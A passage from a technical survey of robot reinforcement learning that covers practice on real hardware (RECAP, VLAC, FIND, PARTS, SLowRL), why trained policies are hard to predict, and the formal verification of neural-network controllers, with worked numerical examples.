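Suppose the robot has picked up a cup by the handle 30% of the time and by the rim 70% of the time. The label was positive for 80% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps, or 0.24 + 0.14 = 38% of all grasps. When asked for a positive action, the policy uses the handle with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. Raising the fraction in the formula to a power strengthens the effect. For example, squaring it and rescaling increases the probability of using the handle to 87%. But the researchers found that high powers can lead to overly aggressive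 movements.

If the robot had never grasped the cup by its base, π₀ would be close to zero for that action and would stay there. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores in a simple way, relying on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to produce new behaviour.

The table gives the practice data and results for each task. Throughput means successful completions per hour, and the changes are relative to the policy trained on demonstrations of the task.

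| Task and time limit | Episodes of practice | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Up 50% | Above 90% after one round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%, with about half the failures |
| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Above 90%, with about half the failures |
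| Box assembly, 600 s | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled, after a drop in the first round | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

Physical Intelligence's web page on $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) reports a larger improvement on the espresso task, stating that the success rate more than doubled. A rate that more than doubled to above 90% must have started below 50%, so failures would have fallen at least fivefold instead of by half. In both accounts, the robot then made coffee for a very long time, 13 hours according to the paper.

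In another test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this improvement came from reward alone, without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but not how much the reward contributed.

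Amin and colleagues also trained a version of PPO on the T-shirt data. They had to limit it to very small changes to keep training stable, and its throughput was far lower, probably because PPO depends on fresh experience, which a few real robots cannot supply every few updates.

### Automating the verdict and the reset

RECAP still needs people to judge episodes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, had a trained model supply the reward. Their model, VLAC, compares two camera images and estimates how much closer to the goal the second is. It learned from more than 4,000 hours of people and robots completing tasks, on the assumption that later images show more progress. In a recording of T frames, the label for going from frame i to frame j is

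$$c = \frac{j-i}{T-i}$$

In a recording of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so it scores 40/80 = 0.5. Going back from frame 60 to frame 20 loses 40 frames when 40 remain, so it scores −40/40 = −1. A robot that moves back and forth therefore loses reward, as long as the model's estimates resemble its training labels. VLAC also learned to recognise a finished task and to give no credit for progress on a different task from the one requested.

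On four tasks with a real arm, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help reduced the practice needed and raised success to 100% on some tasks. This help included replaying demonstrations, returning the robot to difficult situations to practise, and guiding it by hand. Zhai and colleagues call this kind of help more of an art than a science.

Resetting the scene is harder to automate, because a robot that could do it after any failure might not need the training. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that avoids most resets by letting the robot practise whatever the current scene allows. It uses eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After the robot puts a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out.

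A vision-language model looks at the table and lists the feasible tasks. The software picks one at random, weighting each task by one minus its recent success rate. If three feasible tasks have success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot practises them about 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. The model then compares images from before and after the attempt and assigns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

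FIND keeps a pre-trained policy frozen and trains a small *residual policy*, which adds a limited correction to each action. The robot carries out the corrected action only if the critics rate it sufficiently above the original. Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate tests. One run completed 456 episodes in six hours, during which people had to restore the scene 30 times, or every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of these cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it could not separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. The robot once worked for 48 minutes without help.

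In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) concentrate practice on the steps that fail. If a task has four steps that succeed independently 95%, 95%, 50% and 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 43% of the time. Improving the weak step to 90% raises the overall rate to about 77%. If the robot practised the whole task instead, it would spend most of its time on steps it can already do.

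Their method, PARTS, also trains residual policies over a frozen policy, but only for the weak steps. It rewards each attempt at a step separately. A person writes a short specification for each step, and AI coding agents turn it into programs that start the practice, evaluate it and reset the scene. For picking up small LEGO bricks, the residual policy can change only how far the gripper opens. An attempt succeeds if the brick rises at least 5 cm and stays in the gripper for a second. The robot then lowers the brick and tries again.

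After 17 minutes of this practice, the share of bricks sorted within the time limit rose from 54% to 82%. On another robot, 29 minutes of practice at plugging in a cable raised success on the full task from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts. On the harder earbud task, full-task success rose fourfold from a low starting point. The paper reports a combined rise from 32% to 61% for the two-armed robot. This appears to average the LEGO score with earbud success, which would put earbud success at 10% before practice and 40% after.

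### Adjusting a walking robot

Walking robots can also learn on hardware, which can help them adapt to damage. An influential early example is *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, which Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret published in *Nature* in 2015. Before their six-legged robot walked, a search in simulation found about 13,000 gaits for the undamaged robot. The search organised the gaits by how much each leg touched the ground and stored the speed of each.

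The researchers then damaged a leg. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. Suppose a gait predicted to reach 0.30 m/s reaches only 0.05 m/s. The predictions for other gaits that rely on the same leg also fall, but a gait that barely uses that leg keeps its prediction of 0.25 m/s, so the robot tries it next. The robot stopped once a tested gait was at least 90% as fast as the best remaining prediction, which usually took less than two minutes. It never identified which part was broken, and it learned no new movements because it chose from a library that the search had already built.

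Later methods change the walking policy itself, unlike the memory-based controllers of the previous section, whose weights stay fixed. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, restrict how the weights can change. In each layer of the network, they freeze the weight matrix W₀ that came from simulation and add the product of two small matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + B(Ax)$$

In their preferred version, A is a single row and B a single column, which is called a *rank-1* change. Ax is then one number calculated from the layer's inputs x, and B multiplied by that number is added to the layer's outputs. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but the addition has only 512. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the policy it had in simulation.

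A separate *recovery policy* takes over when the robot tilts too far and returns it to a stable stance. The table shows the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four training runs.

| Training method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 change, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

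The recovery policy prevented many failures, and restricting the weight changes prevented most of the rest. The text reports no failures for the rank-1 version, but the jumping figure shows some. The headline 46.5% saving in training time should also be read cautiously, because it averages 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping in tests that moved a policy from one simulator to another. In 60 minutes on a real Unitree Go2, the rank-1 version raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while training all the weights stalled near −15. A motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed throughout, so the result does not yet show that a robot could adjust itself outdoors.

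Daneshmand and colleagues found that they had to adapt the value function as well as the policy. When they kept the value function from simulation unchanged, training failed to produce a good gait. Its value estimates still reflected the simulator's physics, so they credited the wrong actions.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* adapts a 19 kg biped's policy to a heavy load and an oily floor by training it inside a learned model, which keeps the trial and error off the robot. As with other learned simulators, the main danger is that the model predicts success where the real robot would fall. A model trained only on good walking has little basis for predicting a fall. When the researchers trained one on data from a single good policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once.

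They therefore recorded the real robot under 20 different policies, including unfinished ones from earlier in training. In simulation, with the total amount of data fixed, the adapted policy's score rose from 0.15 with data from one policy to 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320. Practice inside the model in two-second attempts led to 93.6% success on a simulated slippery floor, but with 20-second attempts, prediction errors built up and success fell to 12.6%. On the real biped, the researchers tested each adapted policy only in the condition it had adapted to.

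### Signs that training is going wrong

**False success labels** can go unnoticed while the reward rises, as in the drawer experiment. The risk is greater than a classifier's accuracy suggests, because one false success among the many images it checks is enough to end an attempt and reward it. Suppose a classifier checks 100 images per attempt and wrongly reports success in 1% of images of unfinished work. If its errors were independent, 63% of failed attempts would contain at least one false success. The real figure would be lower, because errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together. PARTS reduces the problem by requiring a brick to stay in the gripper for a full second.

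Some outcomes are also hard to see. An earbud resting on its case looks like one that is properly seated in it, so Su and colleagues had a person check those labels. The best judge that Fang and colleagues tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was right on all 100 pairs of test images. During training, the robot's recent success rate was 70.4% by the judge's labels, close to the 71.9% that people measured. A wide gap would have suggested that some of the labels were wrong.

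**Unsafe exploration** usually shows before anything breaks. Commands become jerky, and falls, collisions or human takeovers become more frequent. Daneshmand and colleagues tracked how much the command changed from one step to the next. Over a training run for trotting, this measure fell by 89% with the rank-1 change and by 39% when all weights could change. Their recovery policy depends on limits that a person sets, and they found that limits learned in simulation did not match the real robot. Recording a pool of unfinished policies on a biped also risks falls, and safer data collection is the stated next step for that method.

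**Forgetting** happens because the same weights serve many skills. Training on one task can change a weight that another task relies on, and training on the new data doesn't penalise the damage. Su and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran a rival method that kept updating the whole pre-trained policy. After training, the policy completed the cable task in 4 of 20 attempts, down from 10 before, and sometimes failed to unplug the cable, a step the original policy performed reliably. They ran the rival method without the human corrections it normally uses, so these results don't show the method at its best.

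PARTS, FIND and SLowRL freeze the original policy, so an engineer can always restore the old behaviour by removing what was added. RECAP instead retrains from the pre-trained model in every round, on all the data collected for the task, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift. FIND keeps some chance of practising a mastered task as long as the task is feasible, so the system can detect a drop in performance. Without such checks, a robot may lose a skill weeks before anyone asks for it. Any change to the weights during deployment also raises the question of whether an earlier approval still applies.

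Resetting the scene the same way each time causes a related fault. Su and colleagues found that a residual policy could learn corrections that fitted one arrangement of the earbud case, then fail in the positions that arose during the full task. Its success rate rises during practice but not on the whole task. They reduced the problem by periodically training new networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures.

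A success rate can hide **dependence on the helper**. If a robot completes 18 of 20 attempts but an operator stepped in during nine of those 18, it completed only nine alone. Researchers should record the rate of takeovers alongside the success rate and run the final test without help. *Recova* (2026), which trains robots to imitate corrections instead of learning from reward, reports that the need for human intervention on one task fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds. Corrections also become less useful as the robot improves. Amin and colleagues did not use them on the T-shirt task, because a robot that folds nearly as fast as the expert is hard to correct in time.

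## Why the trained behaviour is hard to predict

When training ends, an engineer has the reward, the training conditions and every weight in the policy, but will still find it hard to predict what the robot will do. This difficulty has six main causes, and several can act at once. Most get worse if the weights keep changing after the robot goes into use.

### The reward leaves behaviour open

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry parcels to a door and receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. It drives at 1 m/s and takes ten steps a second. Two aisles lead to the door, each 20 m long, so either route takes 200 steps and has a return of −200. Someone works at a packing bench in the left aisle, and the robot would pass 30 cm behind them. The right aisle is empty.

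The reward has no term for people, so training doesn't favour the empty aisle. The robot will probably settle on whichever route happened to work first. If the left aisle, where the person is, is 10 cm shorter, its return is −199 and training favours it. Unlike in most cases of reward exploitation, the robot does its task properly on either route.

If a robot makes ten choices in a row, each between two options that don't affect its return, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes with the same return. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that when one objective has several optimal policies, they typically visit different states or take different actions.

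An engineer can test which policy the robot has learned, but the number of checks depends on where the policies differ. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct a bad case. The environment has M branches and every policy earns the same return, but each policy acts unusually on one branch only. Someone who looks up the policy's action in n situations can identify the policy with a probability of at most

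$$\frac{n+1}{M}$$

With 1,000 branches and 100 checks, the probability is at most about 10%. Reaching a two-in-three chance takes at least 666 checks.

The warehouse robot with ten choices is much easier to check, although it has 1,024 possible routes. Observing its choice at each of the ten junctions shows which route it has learned. Shihab and colleagues argue more generally that having many equally good policies makes checking hard only when each check can distinguish very few of them from the rest. Their example is artificial, and they do not argue that ordinary robot tasks resemble it, but a robot that behaves oddly only when a child is sitting on the floor would be similar.

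If the robot keeps learning, an update could switch it from the right aisle to the left. Its return would stay at −200, so the performance log would not show the change.

### Training runs differ

A training run normally starts from random weights and explores with random actions. The seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, determines both. Small differences early on can grow because the policy collects its own training data. If a humanoid happens to take a step, it soon has more data about stepping, while one that keeps falling collects data mostly about falling.

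Training the same robot in the same way but with a different random seed can give a different result. Bohlinger and Peters saw this with STRIDE, their method for teaching simulated humanoids to walk. In its weakest setting, the joints were less stiff and the learner did not use mirrored copies of its experience. The Unitree G1 learned to walk within 83 minutes of experience in four of seven runs, and the Booster T1 did so in one of three.

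With the full method, each robot learned to walk within 14 minutes in both of its runs. The full method is clearly faster, but four runs are too few to show how reliable it is. A method that works only half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four.

Training can produce different results when only the random seed changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that anyone applying a standard statistical test would have concluded that they came from different methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues repeated training 100 times for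 each of five algorithms on 26 Atari video games. They found that a reliable median score required 50 to 100 runs, while most studies used between three and ten.

Newer work shows the same spread on simulated control tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed while most of the others did well. The average describes neither group, and the failed runs fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

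Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread as the gap between a poor run (5th percentile) and a good one (95th percentile), as a share of the possible score range. They compared four algorithms on 21 tasks where every algorithm's good runs made some progress. The average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, an off-policy method, and 12% for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. In their experiments with networks that learned from correct answers, the gap never exceeded 5%. The choice of algorithm therefore makes a large difference to the spread, although even TD-MPC made little progress on 17 of the 48 tasks they gave it.

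A few runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs gave similar results, but the next 17 contradicted them.

Variation is not always large. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found variances that correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. Its algorithms learned from fixed recordings, so a poor early policy could not worsen the data used later in training. This may partly explain the smaller variation.

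The problem also affects robots that learn by imitation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a cheap physical arm to imitate people. With 50 demonstrations, four runs of a method called SmolVLA succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. The variation came mostly from whether the arm started moving at all. For two other methods, the differences between runs were no larger than chance would produce.

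An engineer can usually recreate a particular policy in simulation. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, and five training runs with the same seed produced identical weights. Five runs with different seeds gave final returns with a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. A test result therefore applies to only one set of weights, and a policy retrained with another seed needs a new test.

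Each robot that keeps learning in use is effectively continuing its own training run. Ten robots could leave the factory with the same weights and have ten different policies a month later.

### Small input changes can have large effects

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 200 inputs and every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. If each input randomly rises or falls by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.07. But if every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum changes by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1, about 14 times as much, even though the individual changes are no larger. Random testing is very unlikely to find such a combination, but a deliberate search can. Disturbances can also add up over time if each one pushes a robot that is already off balance.

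Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran such a search on walking policies for ANYmal, the four-legged robot in several earlier examples. They trained a second network, called an *adversary*, by rewarding it for making the robot fall. They first tested a simple policy without vision in simulation, where the adversary could push the robot sideways and forward or backward with up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time.

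The researchers also invited 100 people with a background in robotics to try to make the robot fall. Each had five minutes with joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the robot's movement commands. Three of them succeeded.

The second target was the policy Miki and colleagues used on their mountain hike. This time the adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3° and choose its speed commands, up to 0.5 m/s. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. It stayed upright when the researchers limited the orientation error to 2°. They measured natural errors of almost 3° as the real robot walked across a flat indoor floor.

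Errors of that size do occur, but the adversary could adjust them fifty times a second to suit the robot's posture. Ordinary sensor noise would rarely produce such a harmful combination of errors. The experiment shows that the policy can fail with errors of a realistic size, but not how often it would. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible".

They then retrained the policy, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. New adversaries could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of 5°, and it followed speed commands about as well as before. This retraining may fix only the weakness that the first search found. In the simpler experiment, the researchers retrained the policy against pushes towards one side, and a new adversary made the robot fall mainly by pushing it towards the other side.

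*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for the G1 humanoid. In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded 94.4% of the time under random disturbances but never under targeted disturbances within the same limits. After training against an adversary, the success rate was 97.4% under random disturbances and 95.7% under targeted ones. The physical robot also improved. In 20 attempts on each type of ground, its success rate rose from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes.

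Policies that use cameras have many more inputs to disturb. *BadWAM* (2026) tested robot policies that predict both future images and actions. Small changes to the camera images cut one policy's success rate from nearly 100% to 40–43%, and repeated trials did not bring it back up.

Every update to the weights can remove some of these weak points and create others. An engineer would have to repeat the search after each update, because a failed attack on the old policy is only weak evidence about the new one.

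### The closed loop can amplify errors

The failures in *BadWAM* often built up gradually, without any single disastrous action, because each slightly wrong action changed the next camera image. Whether a small error dies out or grows depends on the policy and the robot's body together. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the error by the same factor k:

$$e_t = k^t e_0$$

Suppose the robot acts 50 times a second and begins with an error of 1 mm. If the error grows by 10% per step, k is 1.1 and the error after one second is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 mm. If it shrinks by 10% per step, about 0.005 mm is left.

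Better measurement helps little when errors grow. With k = 1.1, an error of 1 mm reaches 10 cm after 48 steps, or about one second. If the engineer measures the starting position a thousand times more accurately, the error still reaches 10 cm after 121 steps, or 2.4 seconds.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured this growth for three learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks. It used the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average logarithm of the growth factor per step, which is positive when errors grow and negative when they shrink. For k = 1.1, the exponent is about 0.095.

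In one example, researchers changed the starting tilt of a two-legged walker by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the walker moved quite differently. On all four of the more complex tasks, which involved standing, walking or running, errors grew under every algorithm's policies. On three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms produced policies that made errors shrink. When the researchers switched the control off, errors neither grew nor shrank on any task, so the policies caused the growth.

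The growth of errors eventually levels off, because a walker that stays upright uses only a limited range of postures. An engineer may therefore be able to predict that it will still be walking in ten seconds, but not where its left foot will be. Sometimes even the quality of the walking was uncertain, as one policy with a good average return sometimes earned far less from an almost identical start. Young and Pugeault reduced the problem by penalising the growth of errors during training.

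In a robot that learns during use, the growth factor k can change too. Over ten seconds, an error of 1 mm shrinks to 0.007 mm at k = 0.99 but grows to 14 cm at k = 1.01. An update that moves k by 0.02 can therefore turn a stable movement into an unstable one.

### The world leaves the range of training

Training adjusts the network's weights to do well in the situations that come up during training. The network still produces a command in any other situation, and the command doesn't show whether the situation was familiar. Unfamiliar situations arise partly from the simulation gap, and partly because conditions change after installation as motors weaken and floors get wet.

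Domain randomisation widens the range of conditions a robot is trained on, but the robot needs every condition to stay within its trained range at the same time. Suppose ten properties, such as friction, load and motor strength, each stay within their trained range 99% of the time. If they vary independently, all ten are within range only about 90% of the time.

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained with a single set of physics. When they made the motors 20% weaker, a simulated two-legged walker fell, and a humanoid passed a simple 3-metre walking test in only 62.5% of attempts. Shi and colleagues put a real ANYmal running the mountain-hike policy on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The robot quickly lost its balance on both, but reacted better with the policy they had retrained against the adversary.

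Sudden changes can be especially hard for a robot to handle. *SafeMind* (2026) describes a controller for four-legged robots that allows for uncertainty when it limits risky movements. In stress tests, pushes of 50 newtons caused no failures in 200 episodes. The tests also included steps in the ground and a brief loss of perception, but a sudden loss of friction was the hardest.

Continued learning can help with this problem, because a robot that practises on a wet floor may learn to walk on it. But the robot may also forget how to walk on carpet, so the engineer has to find out again which conditions it can handle.

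### No part of the network corresponds to a requirement

A robot might be required to stay below 0.25 m/s whenever a person is within one metre. In a hand-written controller, one line of code might check the distance and another might cap the speed. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those two lines, and then to a test that runs them.

In a neural network, the distance reading passes through many of the same weights that handle steering and balance. No weight or group of weights is the speed limit, so a reviewer cannot find the limit in the network and check it. If the robot goes too fast near people, the engineer cannot correct one line and leave everything else unchanged. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this opacity among the best-known weaknesses of learned robot policies, along with poor performance in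 unfamiliar conditions and sensitivity to adversarial inputs.

Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but these estimates are a poor substitute for a rule that people can trace. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* trained several networks on the same expert examples and verified that they behaved identically in the test environment. The networks still differed in how much weight they gave each input. An explanation that fits one network may therefore be wrong for another that behaves identically.

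Proof methods treat the whole network as a mathematical function, so they can be used without finding the rule inside it. But they need a precise requirement and usually a model of the robot's surroundings.

A reviewer of written code can compare two versions and concentrate on the lines that changed. But a learning update may change every weight slightly, and the reviewer cannot tell from a million small differences whether the robot still slows down near people. Several methods in the previous section limit how much can change by freezing the original network and training a small addition, though the addition is no easier to read than the rest of the network.

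### What can be predicted, and how written controllers compare

An engineer can rerun a frozen policy as often as necessary, which is impossible with a policy that changes after every attempt. Haridevan and colleagues repeated one simulated task 100 times and got practically identical movements, but only when the policy and the simulator waited for each other at each step. When the two exchanged messages without waiting, the movements diverged from run to run. A physical robot never repeats a movement exactly, and in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* the same network scored differently when the researchers retested it.

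Averages are easier to forecast than single actions. If a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, between 84 and 96 of the next 100 will usually succeed, but nobody can predict which ones will fail. The forecast holds only while the conditions and the policy's weights stay the same.

Hand-written controllers can also behave in ways their designers don't expect, particularly when a robot touches the ground or an object. A foot that lands a few milliseconds early meets different forces, whatever kind of program controls it. In *SafeMind*'s stress tests, conventional controllers based on a model of the robot failed in 3% to 8% of episodes.

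Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. AI coding agents had an hour per session to write a controller that used no neural networks. The researchers tested these controllers and learned policies on the same 40 starting conditions, which the agents had not seen. A controller generally had to succeed in 90% of them. The table shows three of the tests on a humanoid.

| Test | Policy trained with fixed physics | Policy trained with varied physics | Written controllers that passed |
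|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 3 m under four changes, such as weaker motors | Failed | Passed | 6 of 9 |
| Walk 8 m with a high return, under five changes | Passed | Failed | 2 of 9 |
| Walk 3 m under pushes of 100 newtons | Failed | Passed, with noise and delay also varied in training | 0 of 9 |

Wei and colleagues present the second test as a success for written controllers over policies trained with varied physics. But they chose the five changes because the policy trained with fixed physics could already handle them, so a learned policy also passes. In the third test, the best written controller reached 67.5% and the learned policy reached 95%.

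An engineer who can read a controller's code has a better chance of finding out why the robot fell and changing the relevant lines. But readable code did not make the written controllers robust. Three of them matched the learned humanoid's return in a test of speed alone, and all three failed when the motors were weaker.

The comparison is limited because it took place entirely in simulation. Each learned policy also came from a single training run, which is weak evidence because runs differ so much. The written controllers came from short sessions with AI agents, so experienced control engineers might write better ones. On real robots, learned policies have often been more robust on difficult ground, as ANYmal's walks through mud and snow suggest.

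### The argument from trust

Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that before people can trust a robot with decisions that could cause harm, they need repeated good experience of its decisions, and those decisions must be predictable beforehand and explainable afterwards. A robot that changes how it chooses may be neither predictable nor explainable, even to its programmers. Without an explanation, people cannot judge whether a surprising decision was a mistake or a good choice they had not thought of.

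The paper's examples are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into making racist remarks, and the Go program AlphaGo. Neither is a robot, but a network's choices are just as hard to explain in a robot. The paper is less convincing where it calls for decisions that are "deterministic and predictable", as if determinism ensured predictability. A frozen policy can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still produce movements that nobody can foresee, as Young and Pugeault's walker did.

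The argument applies most strongly to robots that learn during use, because part of the good experience that Alaieri and Vellino ask for then came from earlier policies that the robot no longer uses.

Vallor and Bekey point out that refusing to use self-learning machines also carries risks, especially in driving and medicine, where human error does great harm. Ideally, they write, developers would release a self-learning system only once it fails markedly less often in controlled tests than an average person doing the same job. They also ask whether a company may let a car keep learning on public roads, where pedestrians have never agreed to take part. A low average failure rate does not resolve that objection, because the people who bear the risk may not be those who benefit.

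## Proving that a learned controller meets a requirement

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement. For a trained robot, engineers write the requirement as a formula, describe the robot and its surroundings with equations, calculate limits on what the neural network can output, and use those limits to calculate what the closed loop of network, robot and surroundings can do. Software does most of the last two steps. It returns a proof or a counterexample (a situation that leads to a violation), or runs out of time without an answer.

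### Writing the requirement

In the earlier example, a robot must stay below 0.25 m/s whenever a person is within one metre. The robot cannot slow down instantly when someone steps in front of it, so the requirement needs to include a reaction time. It should also specify how long the robot must stay slow.

*Temporal logic* is a notation for such statements. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (⇒). The two main ones are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". In *signal temporal logic*, a version for quantities that vary continuously, each time operator has an interval, given here in seconds. With d for the distance to the nearest person in metres and v for the robot's speed in m/s, the requirement becomes

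$$\Box_{[0,\,3600]}\bigl(d \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\Box_{[0,\,2]}\; v \le 0.25\bigr)$$

The formula means that whenever a person is within 1 m during the next hour, the robot must be moving at 0.25 m/s or less within half a second, and must then stay at or below that speed for at least two seconds. Formulas, like rewards, can have loopholes. Without the inner "always", for example, the robot could comply by braking for an instant every half second and driving fast in between.

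Software can check a recording of the robot against the formula and score how close the robot came to violating it. Wan and colleagues call this score the satisfaction margin. A top speed of 0.20 m/s during the slow stretch gives a margin of 0.05, and a top speed of 0.30 m/s gives a margin of −0.05.

A robot that never moves also satisfies the formula. In a similar example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot that must keep returning to its charging station can comply by never leaving. A safety requirement therefore needs a task requirement alongside it, such as "eventually the parcel is at the door".

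### Modelling the robot and its surroundings

The proof also needs a rule for what happens next. If x is the state, π the policy and f the physics, then

$$x_{t+1} = f\bigl(x_t,\,\pi(x_t)\bigr) = g(x_t)$$

where g stands for one full turn of the closed loop. For the speed requirement, the state has to include the person, so the engineer must assume something about how people move, for example that nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s. If the policy works from sensor readings, the model also needs an equation for what each sensor would read in each state. The proof holds only as far as these assumptions do.

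### Bounding the network's output

In many networks, each unit replaces a negative total with zero. Such a unit, a *ReLU*, computes max(0, z), where z is the total of its weighted inputs. Here is a network with two of them, one input x and one output u:

$$u = \max(0,\,2x-1) + \max(0,\,1-x)$$

Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that u never exceeds 0.7. The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, works out the lowest and highest value of each part and adds them up.

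| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Calculated range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The first row gives an upper limit of 0.8, which is too high to prove the requirement, even though the requirement is true. The output u is 1 − x below x = 0.5 and x above it, so it always lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The limit is too high because the calculation adds the first unit's highest value, at x = 0.6, to the second unit's highest value, at x = 0.4. Splitting the input range at 0.5 shows that u cannot exceed 0.7 in either half, which proves the requirement for the whole range.

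A better method keeps track of how each part depends on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how their verification program does this with straight lines. The first unit's total z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range, max(0, z) never rises above the line 0.5(z + 0.2), which is x − 0.4. The second unit's total is always positive, so that unit equals 1 − x exactly. Adding the two gives

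$$u \le (x - 0.4) + (1 - x) = 0.6$$

The x cancels, and the limit is exact without any splitting. For the lower limit, the program can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives u ≥ 0.4, and α = 0.5 gives the exact limit, u ≥ 0.5. The program searches for good values of α.

In a larger network, the lines fit less well and the errors add up from layer to layer, so the program still has to split the input range. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the requirement for the whole range. If neither works, it divides the range, discards every piece for which it can prove the requirement, and divides the rest again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

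### Why the cost grows

Halving an input's range three times divides it into 8 pieces. If every input must be split this way, the input space has 8⁴ = 4,096 pieces for a network with four inputs and 8¹², or about 69 billion, for one with twelve.

Instead, the program can split each undecided unit into two cases, on and off. In the example, only the first unit was undecided, because its total could be positive or negative. For each combination of cases, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But n undecided units have 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

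Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any permitted input makes a network produce a forbidden output is *NP-complete*. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network once. Finding such an input, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

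Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original argument and repaired them. For instance, nobody had shown that a counterexample always has a description short enough to check quickly. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so using a simple network does not avoid the difficulty in general. The problem can be solved in manageable time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, as the 2ⁿ count suggests.

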